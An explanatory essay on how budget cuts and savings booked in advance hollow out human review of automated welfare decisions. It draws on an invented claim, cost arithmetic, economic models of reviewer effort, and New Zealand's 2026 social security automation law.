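# How budget pressure removes human reviewers from automated public services, and what keeps their review real

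## What human reviewers do in an automated public service

Public agencies now use software for many decisions that officials once made by reading a file, such as whether a person qualifies for income support, how many hours of home care someone gets, or whether a family has to pay money back. An automated decision is one that software makes with no substantial human involvement. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "refuse if monthly income is above the limit". Some of it is a learned model, a program that works out its own way of scoring cases from past data. Rule-based software is older and simpler, but it can still do a great deal of harm. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits in the United States, points to repeated failures of rule-based systems in health coverage, food aid and unemployment insurance.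 It treats both kinds of software together because their errors hurt people in similar ways.

Governments usually respond to worries about errors by promising that a person will check automated outputs. Human review means that a person examines an output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Review takes staff, but agencies often buy the software because they are short of staff and money, so the promise conflicts from the start with the reason for the purchase.

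### One claim from start to finish

The claim and agency in this example are invented, but the steps are ordinary. Marta, a cleaner, loses half her shifts and applies online for income support.

An applicant types in her earnings, her rent and who lives with her. A clerk at a counter or on a help line can catch mistakes at this stage, such as a monthly figure in a weekly box. If nobody staffs the counter or the phone, the mistake stays in the file.

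The next step is data matching, in which the software compares her answers with records that other bodies hold. The tax office's record shows earnings well above what she declared, because her employer has just paid her three months of overdue wages at once. An official could look at the two figures and ask her about them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives nearly the same example. It says that a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and declared income should alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand the case over. It also warns against assuming that such handovers will happen, since a system may have no mechanism for them.

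An agency can hand cases over to officials by setting a confidence threshold, the score below which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it alone. Suppose the matching software scores how likely it is that the tax record belongs to Marta, and the agency sets the threshold at 0.90. Her name, birth date and tax number all match, the score is 0.97, and no official sees the case. But Marta's problem is what the record means, which the score doesn't measure. Fixed-rule software may produce no score, so someone has to write an explicit instruction, such as "send to an official if the two income figures differ by more than a fifth".

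The software then treats the tax figure as her regular pay, finds her over the limit and proposes a refusal. A refusal is an adverse decision, meaning any decision to refuse, cut, suspend or reclaim something, or to remove a person's content from an online platform.

Marta's agency has a reviewer, Jonas, look at the refusal before sending it. He can confirm it, ask her for a payslip, or override it, which means replacing the system's output with a different decision. Some agencies would send the refusal without review.

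If Jonas confirms the refusal, Marta gets a notice and can then intervene herself. She is the only person who knows about the overdue wages. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain that benefits applicants in the United States generally have a right to notice of the decision, to the reasons for it, and to a hearing before a human officer. They also report that the notices are often vague or contradictory, so people cannot tell what they need to prove. An official who answers Marta's call can reopen the case if the agency allows it.

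The last step is the appeal, where a different person looks at the file. But Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban found that hearing officers often defer to the software's decision, or have no other standard to judge it by because the software has replaced the earlier criteria.

### Review before, review after, and oversight of the system

Jonas reviews the refusal before it takes effect. If he catches the mistake, Marta pays her rent on time. Reviewing every case this way takes officials' time and delays everyone in the queue, including people whose cases had no mistakes.

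Review after the decision is cheaper, because officials look only at the cases that people contest. It also moves work onto the claimant, who goes without the money while she contests the decision, and it misses every error that nobody challenges. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a Dutch system of this kind from 1990, in which cameras recorded speeding cars and a central agency's computers sent out the fines. An official with legal judgement looked at a case only if the driver appealed, and few drivers did.

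An agency's technical or policy staff can oversee the system as a whole. They can notice that overdue wages are producing hundreds of wrong refusals, and can change the rule or stop the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that someone with more authority than front-line staff should fix the tool, rather than leaving those staff to correct each result by hand.

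A reviewer's place in the chain of decisions therefore doesn't guarantee control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play around running AI systems, separates the person who must approve each decision from the person who watches from outside and can step in. Someone who approves decisions without checking them may provide less real oversight than an attentive outside monitor. But a monitor who looks at patterns will probably never see Marta's case, because her facts may be too unusual to form one. An agency needs both approvers and monitors, and neither can make up for a bad system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against using a system that needs frequent human correction to work.

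### What a reviewer needs

To get a claim right, a human reviewer must be there to look at it (presence), have enough time to look properly (time), have the facts (information), and have the power to change the result (authority).

Budget pressure can first reduce the number of reviewers present. For example, an agency may leave eight of its twelve reviewer posts vacant but keep all twelve on its organization chart. The four remaining reviewers read as many refusals as they can, and the rest go out unread when a deadline passes.

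An agency can also fill every post but give each reviewer 400 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, which is about 67 seconds a case. If comparing a tax record with a payslip takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do it for 45 of the 400 and has no time for the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about checking software that AI systems write, holds that a case belongs in a review queue only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs.

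Information is easier to lose without anyone noticing. Jonas's screen may read "Income over limit. Confirm refusal?" without showing the income or the limit. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to see the raw data a claimant entered, alongside the factors that produced the result. The data help only staff who know the benefit well. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers lose expertise in their own field as automated systems are introduced.

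A reviewer also needs the authority to change the result. Jonas may see the overdue wages and know that the refusal is wrong, but find that the software accepts no other answer or lets him adjust the result only within a narrow margin. Governments sometimes withdraw this authority on purpose, as Australia did with its aged care assessment tool. It can also lapse informally. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Its checklist therefore covers whether the job description states the power to override, and whether staff can halt a whole system without reprisal.

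If reviewers have too little time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes, their review is nominal and exists only on paper. An organisation chart records posts and reporting lines, so it looks the same before and after review becomes nominal, as does the public description of the service. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, or whether it makes any difference.

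An agency can lose its human reviewers without anyone deciding to abolish review. This can happen through a booked saving, which officials write into future years' budgets before anyone has shown that the system meant to produce it works. The wage bill then has to fall on schedule, so if the software needs more checking than expected, the agency has already given up the money for reviewers.

Similar lists of conditions appear in work on different subjects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), on catastrophic risk from AI, lists usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) borrows a list from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (the reviewer can know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond to authority and information. The four requirements leave out fitting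 intentions, which matter because a reviewer with every resource may still not care to look. All of these accounts rest on reasoning, which makes the four requirements plausible but does not show how much worse review gets when one is missing.

To judge its reviewers' effect, an agency needs to know both their override rate and their catch rate. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the system's output. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers find and correct. Suppose a reviewer named Jonas reviews 1,000 cases, 50 of which the system got wrong, and changes 30. His override rate is 3%. If 20 of his changes corrected errors, his catch rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The other 10 changes made correct decisions wrong. The agency ends up with 40 wrong decisions instead of 50, so his 30 overrides reduced the number of errors by only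 10.

In practice, nobody knows the figure of 50 in advance, but an agency can estimate the catch rate by placing seeded test cases, each with a known error, in a reviewer's queue. If Jonas finds 8 of 20 seeded errors, his catch rate on those is 40%. The override rate alone is a cruder signal, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, whatever the official process is.

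### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Before the software, Jonas's predecessor would have decided Marta's claim. The classic account of that work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He used the term street-level bureaucrats for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do it, such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers. His central claim is that these workers make policy. A legislature may pass a benefit law, but the public gets the result of thousands of decisions made in crowded offices, including the routines and shortcuts that staff invent to get through the day.

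Lipsky also explained why managers never eliminate discretion. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. Others call for a response to the particular person, and the public wants agencies to be compassionate in special circumstances as well as impartial. Adding rules does not remove discretion, because once the rules are numerous and contradictory enough, staff choose which ones to enforce.

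Two decades later, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that in one type of agency discretion no longer lay with street-level officials. Their main case is the Dutch student grant. Officials once knew many applicants personally, sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step required someone to standardise the step before it, and the officials' room for judgement shrank. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, "they merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. The officials' review had become nominal some forty years before the current arguments about AI, in a system that used fixed rules rather than a learned model.

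A new law in 1986 removed the button. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only after a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data, agencies exchange records directly, and staff no longer handle individual cases. The remaining staff build and run the system, manage it, or answer questions and handle complaints.

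When a service is automated, system designers and the legal specialists who help turn the law into code decide what vague words in the law mean. The Dutch designers had to translate the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects everyone the rule covers, rather than one caseworker's clients. In Marta's case, whoever treated a lump sum of overdue wages as regular pay made policy in Lipsky's sense, probably without ever meeting a claimant. Caseworkers also have little chance to warn the designers. AUTO-WELF reports that agencies rarely involve caseworkers, or the people the systems affect, directly in design.

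The account covers only large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and it explicitly leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### What discretion is good for and what it costs

Human reviewers can use discretion to deal with facts that a system's designers did not foresee. Under the older Dutch traffic system, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. The automated system could not make that reduction, and the new law did not allow it. Bovens and Zouridis call the resulting injustice a form of arbitrariness too, caused by rigidity instead of bias. Lipsky wrote that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

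The same discretion let a Dutch official refuse a grant because he saw the student arrive by car. Officials gave girls less than boys, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. Lipsky, who was sympathetic to street-level workers, wrote that under heavy caseloads they can fall into favouritism and stereotyping. In one of his examples, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 to integrate its housing projects by race, under which applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants coached them on how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files. People are also slow, and two of them will decide the same case differently.

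A reviewer's override can introduce an error as well as remove one, and there is a real case for full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson from 2000, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on the system too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest from this that the worst of the three arrangements may be the half-automated office, like the one where Jonas works, in which a person at a screen accepts what the computer proposes.

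## Why review looks wasteful to the office that pays for it

Ordinary budgeting can reduce review to a formality even when no one is careless. Suppose Marta's agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 4,000 of them wrongly refuse someone a benefit worth $1,500. Officials review every decision and catch half of the wrongful refusals. Each review takes ten minutes and costs $15 in staff time. These figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the benefit is a single payment, the system makes no other kind of mistake, and reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. The arithmetic is the same whether the system uses fixed rules or a learned model.

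### What the agency's accounts leave out

The 100,000 reviews cost $15 each, or $1.5m in total. Reviewers find 2,000 of the 4,000 wrongful refusals, so claimants receive $3m that the law entitles them to. Each corrected refusal costs $750 in staff time. The agency's accounts count both the $1.5m in wages and the $3m in benefits as spending, $4.5m in total. They have no entry for the money claimants would have lost without review, because an agency doesn't record what it wrongly failed to pay.

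Now a manager cuts the review to two minutes, so it costs $3 a case. The reviewer has time to read a summary screen but not to compare a tax record with a payslip, and the catch rate falls to 10%.

| Review per decision | Staff cost | Benefits restored | Agency's spending | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | 4,000 |
| 2 minutes | $0.3m | $0.6m | $0.9m | 3,600 |
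| 10 minutes | $1.5m | $3.0m | $4.5m | 2,000 |

The cut saves the agency $3.6m, of which only $1.2m is staff time. The other $2.4m is benefits that 1,600 people qualify for but no longer get, though in the accounts it looks like an efficiency gain. A manager tracking the cost per correction won't notice the problem, because $0.3m divided by 400 corrections is still $750.

If the errors are overpayments, correcting them saves the agency money instead of adding to its spending. Suppose the 4% are awards of $1,500 to people who don't qualify. Ten-minute reviews still cost $1.5m, but they now prevent $3m in overpayments, for a net saving of $1.5m. Two-minute reviews save only $0.3m, so cutting reviews from ten minutes to two, which saved $3.6m before, now loses $1.2m. An agency that followed its own accounts would therefore check awards carefully and approve refusals with little scrutiny, even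 if its reviewers were equally good at both.

Appeals make the agency bear some of the cost of wrongful refusals, but probably not enough to change its decision to cut review. The $3.6m saving is $2,250 for each of the 1,600 extra people refused. If all of them appealed and won, the agency would pay each of them $1,500, so the cut would lose money only if a hearing cost more than $750. If one in ten appealed and won, the cut would lose money only if a hearing cost more than $21,000.

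Some offices pay their staff from one budget while benefits come from another. When reviewers restore a benefit or prevent an overpayment, the staff budget doesn't change, so the office sees only their wages and all review looks like pure cost.

### What a low override rate can mean

When reviewers spent ten minutes on each case, they changed 2,000 decisions, an override rate of 2%. After the cut, they change 400, or 0.4%. A manager who sees only the override rate could reasonably think that the software has improved and question spending $300,000 a year on reviewers who rarely disagree with it.

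If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the override rate equals the system's error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so neither of those rates can be worked out from the override rate alone. Each row below shows a combination of the two that produces 400 overrides in 100,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% | 0 |
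| 0.8% | 50% | 0.4% | 400 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1,600 |
| 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 3,600 |

The top row describes an accurate system with perfect reviewers, and the bottom row describes Marta's agency after the cut. A low override rate can come from either, so it can't justify the next cut. If the manager cuts the review again, to one minute and a 5% catch rate, the override rate drops to 0.2% and the case for review looks even weaker, though the cut itself caused the drop.

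The EDPS checklist avoids this problem by listing the error detection rate and the override frequency as separate measures of oversight. Its advice against systems that need frequent correction is harder to apply, because an agency that counted only overrides could make a bad system look fit for use by giving its reviewers less time to correct it.

Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into groups. It was meant to advise job centre clerks, who would have the last word. Early statistics showed that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider the result in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from their supervisors. Clerks had reasons to leave a doubtful result alone,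 so the figure doesn't show that they agreed with the other 99% of scores, or that the scores were wrong.

Reviewers may not be able to tell from their own experience whether they judge better than the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine through a long run of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor learns whether the machine was right only if they act. Under some conditions the supervisor never stops hesitating and regularly overrules the machine, and sometimes wrongly comes to believe that the machine is better. Benefit refusals seem likely to have the same gap, because an auditor can check a payment later, but a reviewer learns nothing from a refused claimant who doesn't appeal.

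### Why careful review gets more expensive as errors get rarer

So far, this section has treated the length of a review as the manager's decision. Economists have also asked how reviewers use that time, and why a better automated system might make good review harder to buy.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a reviewer whose system is nearly always right must work hard to check outputs that turn out to be fine, so the pay needed to keep that person vigilant rises sharply as the system improves. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a related result with a separate model, in which AI raises productivity but makes careful effort more expensive to motivate.

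Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out the argument in a simple model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer can't see, and catches any error with probability q(e). The final decision is wrong only if the system errs and the reviewer misses the error, so final accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Effort is also tedious and tiring for the reviewer, and c(e) measures that burden.

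Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct decision. A reviewer who makes no effort and confirms everything is still right 96% of the time when p is 4%, and so collects 96% of the rewards on offer. Effort can only win the remaining 4%. Take the simplest case in the paper, where q(e) = e and the cost of effort is e²/2. The reviewer's expected gain is R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2, which is largest when e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p:

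- With p at 4%, the reward is 12.5 per correct case.
- With p at 0.4%, the reward is 125 per correct case.

The effort itself costs the reviewer 0.125 in these units, so the employer has to offer 100 times that cost at the higher error rate and 1,000 times at the lower one. If an effort of 0.5 costs a reviewer the equivalent of $1 a case in tedium, rewards for 100,000 decisions come to roughly $10m a year with the worse system and $100m with the better one. Review also improves accuracy less with the better system, from 99.6% to 99.8%, compared with 96% to 98% with the worse one.

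Yin and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond the example. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They then consider any rule that pays according to which answers were right, including bonuses above a threshold, random spot checks, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the lower bound they prove rises more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, this bound rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so a fall in the error rate from 4% to 0.4% raises it by about 70% instead of tenfold.

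The general proof requires one pay rule to work at every possible error rate, and it treats the number of cases in a batch as fixed. An employer who knew the error rate could do better. Suppose the system errs in 0.4% of cases, and the agency pays 206 for each batch of 250 cases that contains no errors and nothing for any other batch. With the same simple cost of effort, the reviewer's best choice is again an effort of 0.5, and the expected pay is about 125 per batch, compared with about 125 per case under the straight-line rule. But reviewers who put in the agreed effort would still earn nothing on about four batches in ten, and the agency would have to pay someone else to review the cases properly to find out whether all 250 decisions were right.

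That last cost applies to every accuracy-based scheme, and Yin and colleagues note that their bounds do not include it. They propose planting test cases in the queue and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the system fails on its own.

Managers who can't or won't pay for vigilance have three options, according to Wharton. They can limit or delay the better system, drop review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. In the simple model, the less reliable system can lead to fewer wrong decisions. With the reward fixed at 12.5, a system that errs in 6% of cases leads to effort of 0.75, and 1.5% of final decisions are wrong. With a system that errs in 4% of cases, effort falls to 0.5 and 2% of final decisions are wrong. The effect reverses once the system gets much better.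 At an error rate of 0.4%, effort almost vanishes, but only 0.38% of final decisions are wrong.

### Do the models describe salaried officials?

Jonas earns a salary. Few public agencies pay reviewers for each correct decision, and few could, for the reason just given. Taken literally, the models predict that an official whose pay never depends on accuracy makes no effort, however bad the system is. That can't be true of public servants in general.

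The model can still work if the reward is whatever a reviewer gains from being right, such as pride in the work or relief at not having hurt someone. Suppose this is worth a constant 12.5 to Jonas. His effort is then 0.5 when the system errs in 4% of cases and 0.05 when it errs in 0.4%. His catch rate drops from 50% to 5% because there are fewer errors to find, though his character and pay haven't changed.

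Many officials may read a file properly because that is the job, whether or not they find a mistake. This norm doesn't weaken as errors get rarer, but the economic models leave it out because they treat professional norms as a wish for good results. Wharton's warning to executives that "Professional norms alone are not enough" when AI rarely fails rests on an economic argument, not on measurements of professionals. The experiments by Yin and colleagues don't supply those measurements, because they used survey and protein data with simulated reviewers who respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Experiments on how well people attend to rare errors are better evidence on this point.

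*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) offers a model that fits a salaried office better, since it needs no accuracy bonus. A worker gains something when a task goes well, loses something when it goes badly, and spends effort on checking. The institution has different stakes. In an illustrative example, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker stops checking while the institution would still want more of it. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI. The gain from checking is again proportional to the AI's error rate, and because the worker compares whole ways of working, a small difference in skill can switch someone from checking to not checking.

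Unlike the simpler model, theirs also accounts for the work of redoing a task when a worker finds an error. In a benefits office, confirming a refusal may take one click, while overriding it may require a new calculation, a letter and a note to a supervisor. Each override leaves a reviewer with a daily quota less time for the next cases.

Public employers can also punish, which in theory avoids the paradox. Yin and colleagues assume that pay for a task can't fall below zero. If an employer could fine a reviewer heavily for every missed error, it would get the same effort without the enormous rewards. Agencies do have disciplinary powers, but they may use them to discourage overrides rather than missed errors. The Polish clerks feared their supervisors when they considered departing from the computer's result. If officials are held responsible for wrong overrides but nobody is for wrong confirmations,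 it is safest for them to confirm.

The models fit public offices least well in assuming that workers choose their own effort and that this effort is hidden. In Marta's agency, a manager openly set the review at two minutes, and the catch rate fell to 10% without anyone shirking. The economists' reasoning probably describes the budget holder better than Jonas. As the system improves, each extra minute of review finds less, and the budget holder who decides whether to pay for it doesn't live on the benefit.

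### When review costs more than it is worth

The budget holder may still be right. For the system that really does err in only 0.4% of cases, restoring the full ten-minute review, with its 50% catch rate, still costs $1.5m. It corrects 200 wrongful refusals and restores $0.3m in benefits, so the agency spends $7,500 of staff time on each $1,500 benefit. The same money might do more for claimants if the agency spent it on a staffed help line. Counting only the benefit itself, ten-minute reviews pay for themselves when the error rate is above 2%.

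A wrongful refusal can cost someone much more than $1,500, for example if it leads to an eviction. At an error rate of 0.4%, the harm would have to reach $7,500 before the review was worth its price. Some people would also say that a claimant has a right to have a person look at the case, even if review costs more than the harm it prevents. That is a reasonable position, but it is a different argument, and anyone who makes it should be willing to pay the $1.5m.

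Adding a person also doesn't always improve the result. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which Alex Moehring and colleagues gave hundreds of professional radiologists access to a diagnostic AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with it than without it. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence when it often rested on information they had already seen. Reading scans differs from checking refusals, where the reviewer may have a payslip that the software never saw.

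Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. When tasks are complex, people and machines together can give the best economic return, but only if each improves the other's work. Otherwise the combination can do worse than either alone, because the organisation pays for both and gets too little back.

A fall in effort is not always a loss, either. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either take more care over each project or finish more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, spending less time on each project as the AI improves is the right response, and total output rises. In a benefits office, that would mean a shorter queue. But a worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI then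 lowers total output. Underrating the AI is less harmful because output still rises, though more slowly. A manager who reads a 0.4% override rate as a 0.4% error rate, when the true error rate is 4%, overrates the system by underestimating its errors tenfold.

An agency can also make review cheaper without making it worse. According to Wharton's account, Cachon advises that anything that makes inspection quicker or easier helps. In the simple model, if a better screen puts the payslip beside the tax record and makes a given amount of effort half as burdensome, the same reward produces twice the effort. Knowing where a system tends to fail also helps. Suppose half of the 4,000 wrongful refusals fall among 10,000 cases in which two income records conflict. Ten-minute reviews of those cases alone cost $150,000 and correct 1,000 refusals, at $150 each instead of $750, but the other 2,000 wrongful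 refusals are among 90,000 cases that nobody reads.

All of these choices depend on the system's true error rate. At 4%, full review of decisions at Marta's agency returns twice what it costs, and at 0.4% it returns a fifth of its cost. To learn the rate, the agency needs people to examine some cases thoroughly, including ones that reviewers have already confirmed. That work also costs money, and it will look even more wasteful in the accounts than ordinary review because most of the reopened files will turn out to be correct.

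## Savings written into the budget before the system works

The manager who cut reviews at Marta's agency from ten minutes to two could restore the ten minutes a year later. Restoring them is much harder when the saving has been written into the budget, because the finance ministry lowers the agency's future funding before the software has decided any cases.

### How a booked saving works

Governments usually plan several years ahead from a baseline, the money an agency will get in each future year if ministers decide nothing new. Suppose officials at Marta's agency expect better software to shorten reviews to two minutes from the third year, saving $1.2m a year in staff costs. They take that amount off the baseline for the third year and every year after, and the minister can promise the money to something else straight away.

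In the third year, the software still makes the same mistakes. Before the cut, the agency could keep its reviewers without anyone having to make a decision. Now it has to ask for $1.2m of new spending to pay them the same wages for the same work, and the minister has to win that money in competition with hospitals and schools or cut something else.

A budgeted saving can also come from paying less in benefits. The agency might expect more frequent automated checks to stop $3m of payments a year, and lower its benefit forecast to match. The law still obliges it to pay everyone who qualifies, so a wrong forecast doesn't by itself take money from anyone. But if someone then proposes telephoning people before stopping their payments, the agency would have to pay the callers and give up whatever part of the $3m would have come from people who turn out to qualify.

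There is a reasonable argument for booking savings early, because otherwise an agency can buy expensive software, keep all its old costs and never have to show a result. The danger lies in booking savings before anyone has tested the system, or booking a reduction in payments without knowing how many of the people who lose them are entitled to the money.

### New Zealand's Budget 2025 line

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which runs benefits, has published much of its budget advice, so outsiders can follow a saving written into the budget from its first estimate onward. The software applies fixed rules and is not generative AI.

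In November 2024, officials estimated in the Ministry of Social Development's *Budget 2025 update and bilateral advice* (2024) that changing several automated processes would save NZ$163.1m over five years. They said the changes would need new IT and create more work for frontline staff, and that the ministry could not make them unless the benefit savings paid for both. By February 2025, the estimate had risen to NZ$220m in the ministry's *Budget 2025* (2025), a briefing for a meeting with the finance minister. The briefing also proposed spending part of the money on a year of free school breakfasts (NZ$1.23m), waterproof jackets for children (NZ$750,000) and parenting programmes (NZ$38m). Parliament passed the last of the laws that the package needed fifteen months after the briefing.

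The final figure was lower. In the Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes*, officials set out the effect on the operating budget by year:

| Financial year | Effect on spending (NZ$m) |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | +0.021 |
| 2025/26 | +0.029 |
| 2026/27 | −21.155 |
| 2027/28 | −52.594 |
| 2028/29 and later years | −84.180 |
| Total | −157.879 |

A further NZ$8.3m of capital spending pays for setup. More than half of the total savings, NZ$84.2m, falls in the last year. The Ministry of Social Development carries that amount forward into later years, although the total counts it only once. In its *Budget 2026*, the ministry booked another NZ$54.5m in savings over four years from the same initiative.

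Budget 2024 had already counted on savings from reducing housing support by taking into account what boarders pay towards a household's costs. In January 2025, officials writing in the Ministry of Social Development's *Introducing mandatory reviews* (2025) asked for a change in the law so that software could review certain benefits at least once a year. They needed these reviews to carry out the Budget 2024 decision.

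The fullest account of where the savings come from is the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), an analysis that officials prepare before ministers decide on a law. A footnote attributes the forecast benefit savings to more eligibility checks, more people receiving the correct amount, and more suspensions and cancellations. The ministry gives one combined figure for all three, so readers can't tell how much of the saving comes from people who no longer qualify and how much from people who qualify but didn't answer a letter.

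Officials considered having a person process every annual review but rejected the idea because the ministry could not employ enough staff. The ministry's other figures make this believable. Granting the Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement, by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. The ministry also processed over 400,000 medical certificates for one benefit in a year. Automating the heating payment serves people well, since they get the money without having to apply.

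### What the 2026 Act automates

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act under urgency, which in this case skipped the committee stage where the public can comment. The Act passed its third reading on 29 May 2026 and received assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026). It lets the ministry approve an automated system to make any decision under the laws and programmes the ministry administers. Before, the ministry had explicit authority to automate decisions for only a few purposes, the first being the treatment of child support payments from July 2023.

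The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) describes one of the first uses, in yearly reviews of two benefits for people raising children whose parents cannot care for them. The ministry sends the carer the details it holds. If the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, the software continues the payment and sets the next review date. If the carer doesn't reply in time, the software suspends the payment. The software also identifies people whom the rules excuse from review, which in the ministry's original design included anyone in hospital for more than 13 weeks.

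According to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the ministry must give people at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. If the person reports a change, a staff member handles the case. If the person does not respond for eight weeks after a suspension, or two years for pensioners, the ministry cancels the payment.

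The Act requires staff to review some cases before a payment continues. They must consider asking for more information when someone has declared no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, or receives only supplementary help and declares no income. In these cases, the ministry may be paying too much. But no official has to review a case before a payment is suspended because the recipient did not respond. The accounts of Marta's agency would encourage the same split, in which staff check payments but software stops them without review.

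Establishing that a carer has not replied needs no judgement, but working out why does. The software treats a carer who has moved house, or is too ill to open the post, the same as one whose grandchild has gone back to her parents. The ministry acknowledged in its impact statement that some disabled people may find it hard to reply to medical reviews in time, and it offers extensions to people who contact it and have a good reason.

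The only saving that the ministry ties to this Act also comes from caregivers not replying. When a dependent child turns 18, a parent's or carer's benefit may still include that child until the end of the year if the child is in education and not financially independent. If the caregiver didn't reply, software under the old process assumed that the child was still dependent, whereas under the new process it removes the child from the benefit. The ministry expects this change to save about NZ$20.5m net over five years, roughly 13% of the NZ$158m written into the budget. It attributes the rest to the wider package, which includes the yearly reviews that a separate Act introduced in 2025.

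No person checked these cases under the old process either. The saving comes from changing what the software does when the caregiver doesn't reply. Officials considered having staff examine each case and thought this might lead to more considered decisions and more accurate payments, but they rejected the idea because it would add to the pressure on frontline staff. The chosen version still adds some new work, because when a caregiver replies, staff decide how long the child stays on the benefit.

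### The safeguards

By law, the ministry must control any automated system it uses and be satisfied that the system is reasonably reliable, and at least one person must always be available to make the decision instead. Staff may replace an automated decision with one that is more favourable to the person. People have the same rights of review and appeal as if an official had decided.

The ministry must also follow its own automated decision-making standard, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023) sets out in full. Before automating a decision, the ministry has to assess whether the system is accurate and whether it denies people their full entitlement. It has to tell people when software made a decision and how to challenge it, and a person must handle any challenge. If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias, it must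 put substantial human involvement back into the process.

The 2026 Act gives the standard a stronger legal basis. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lists seven topics the standard must cover, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. It also adds a requirement that the ministry consult the Human Rights Commission, as well as the Privacy Commissioner, before changing the standard.

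For what Jonas needs, these safeguards are strong on authority but weaker on presence and time. By law, a New Zealand official can override in the claimant's favour, a power many reviewers elsewhere lack. The law also requires one or more people to be available, but not enough people for the volume of cases. The standard's section on human oversight calls for a contact point, a way to appeal and a human decision on the appeal, all of which begin only when the claimant acts. It sets no minimum time per case and does not direct the ministry to measure how many wrong suspensions its staff catch.

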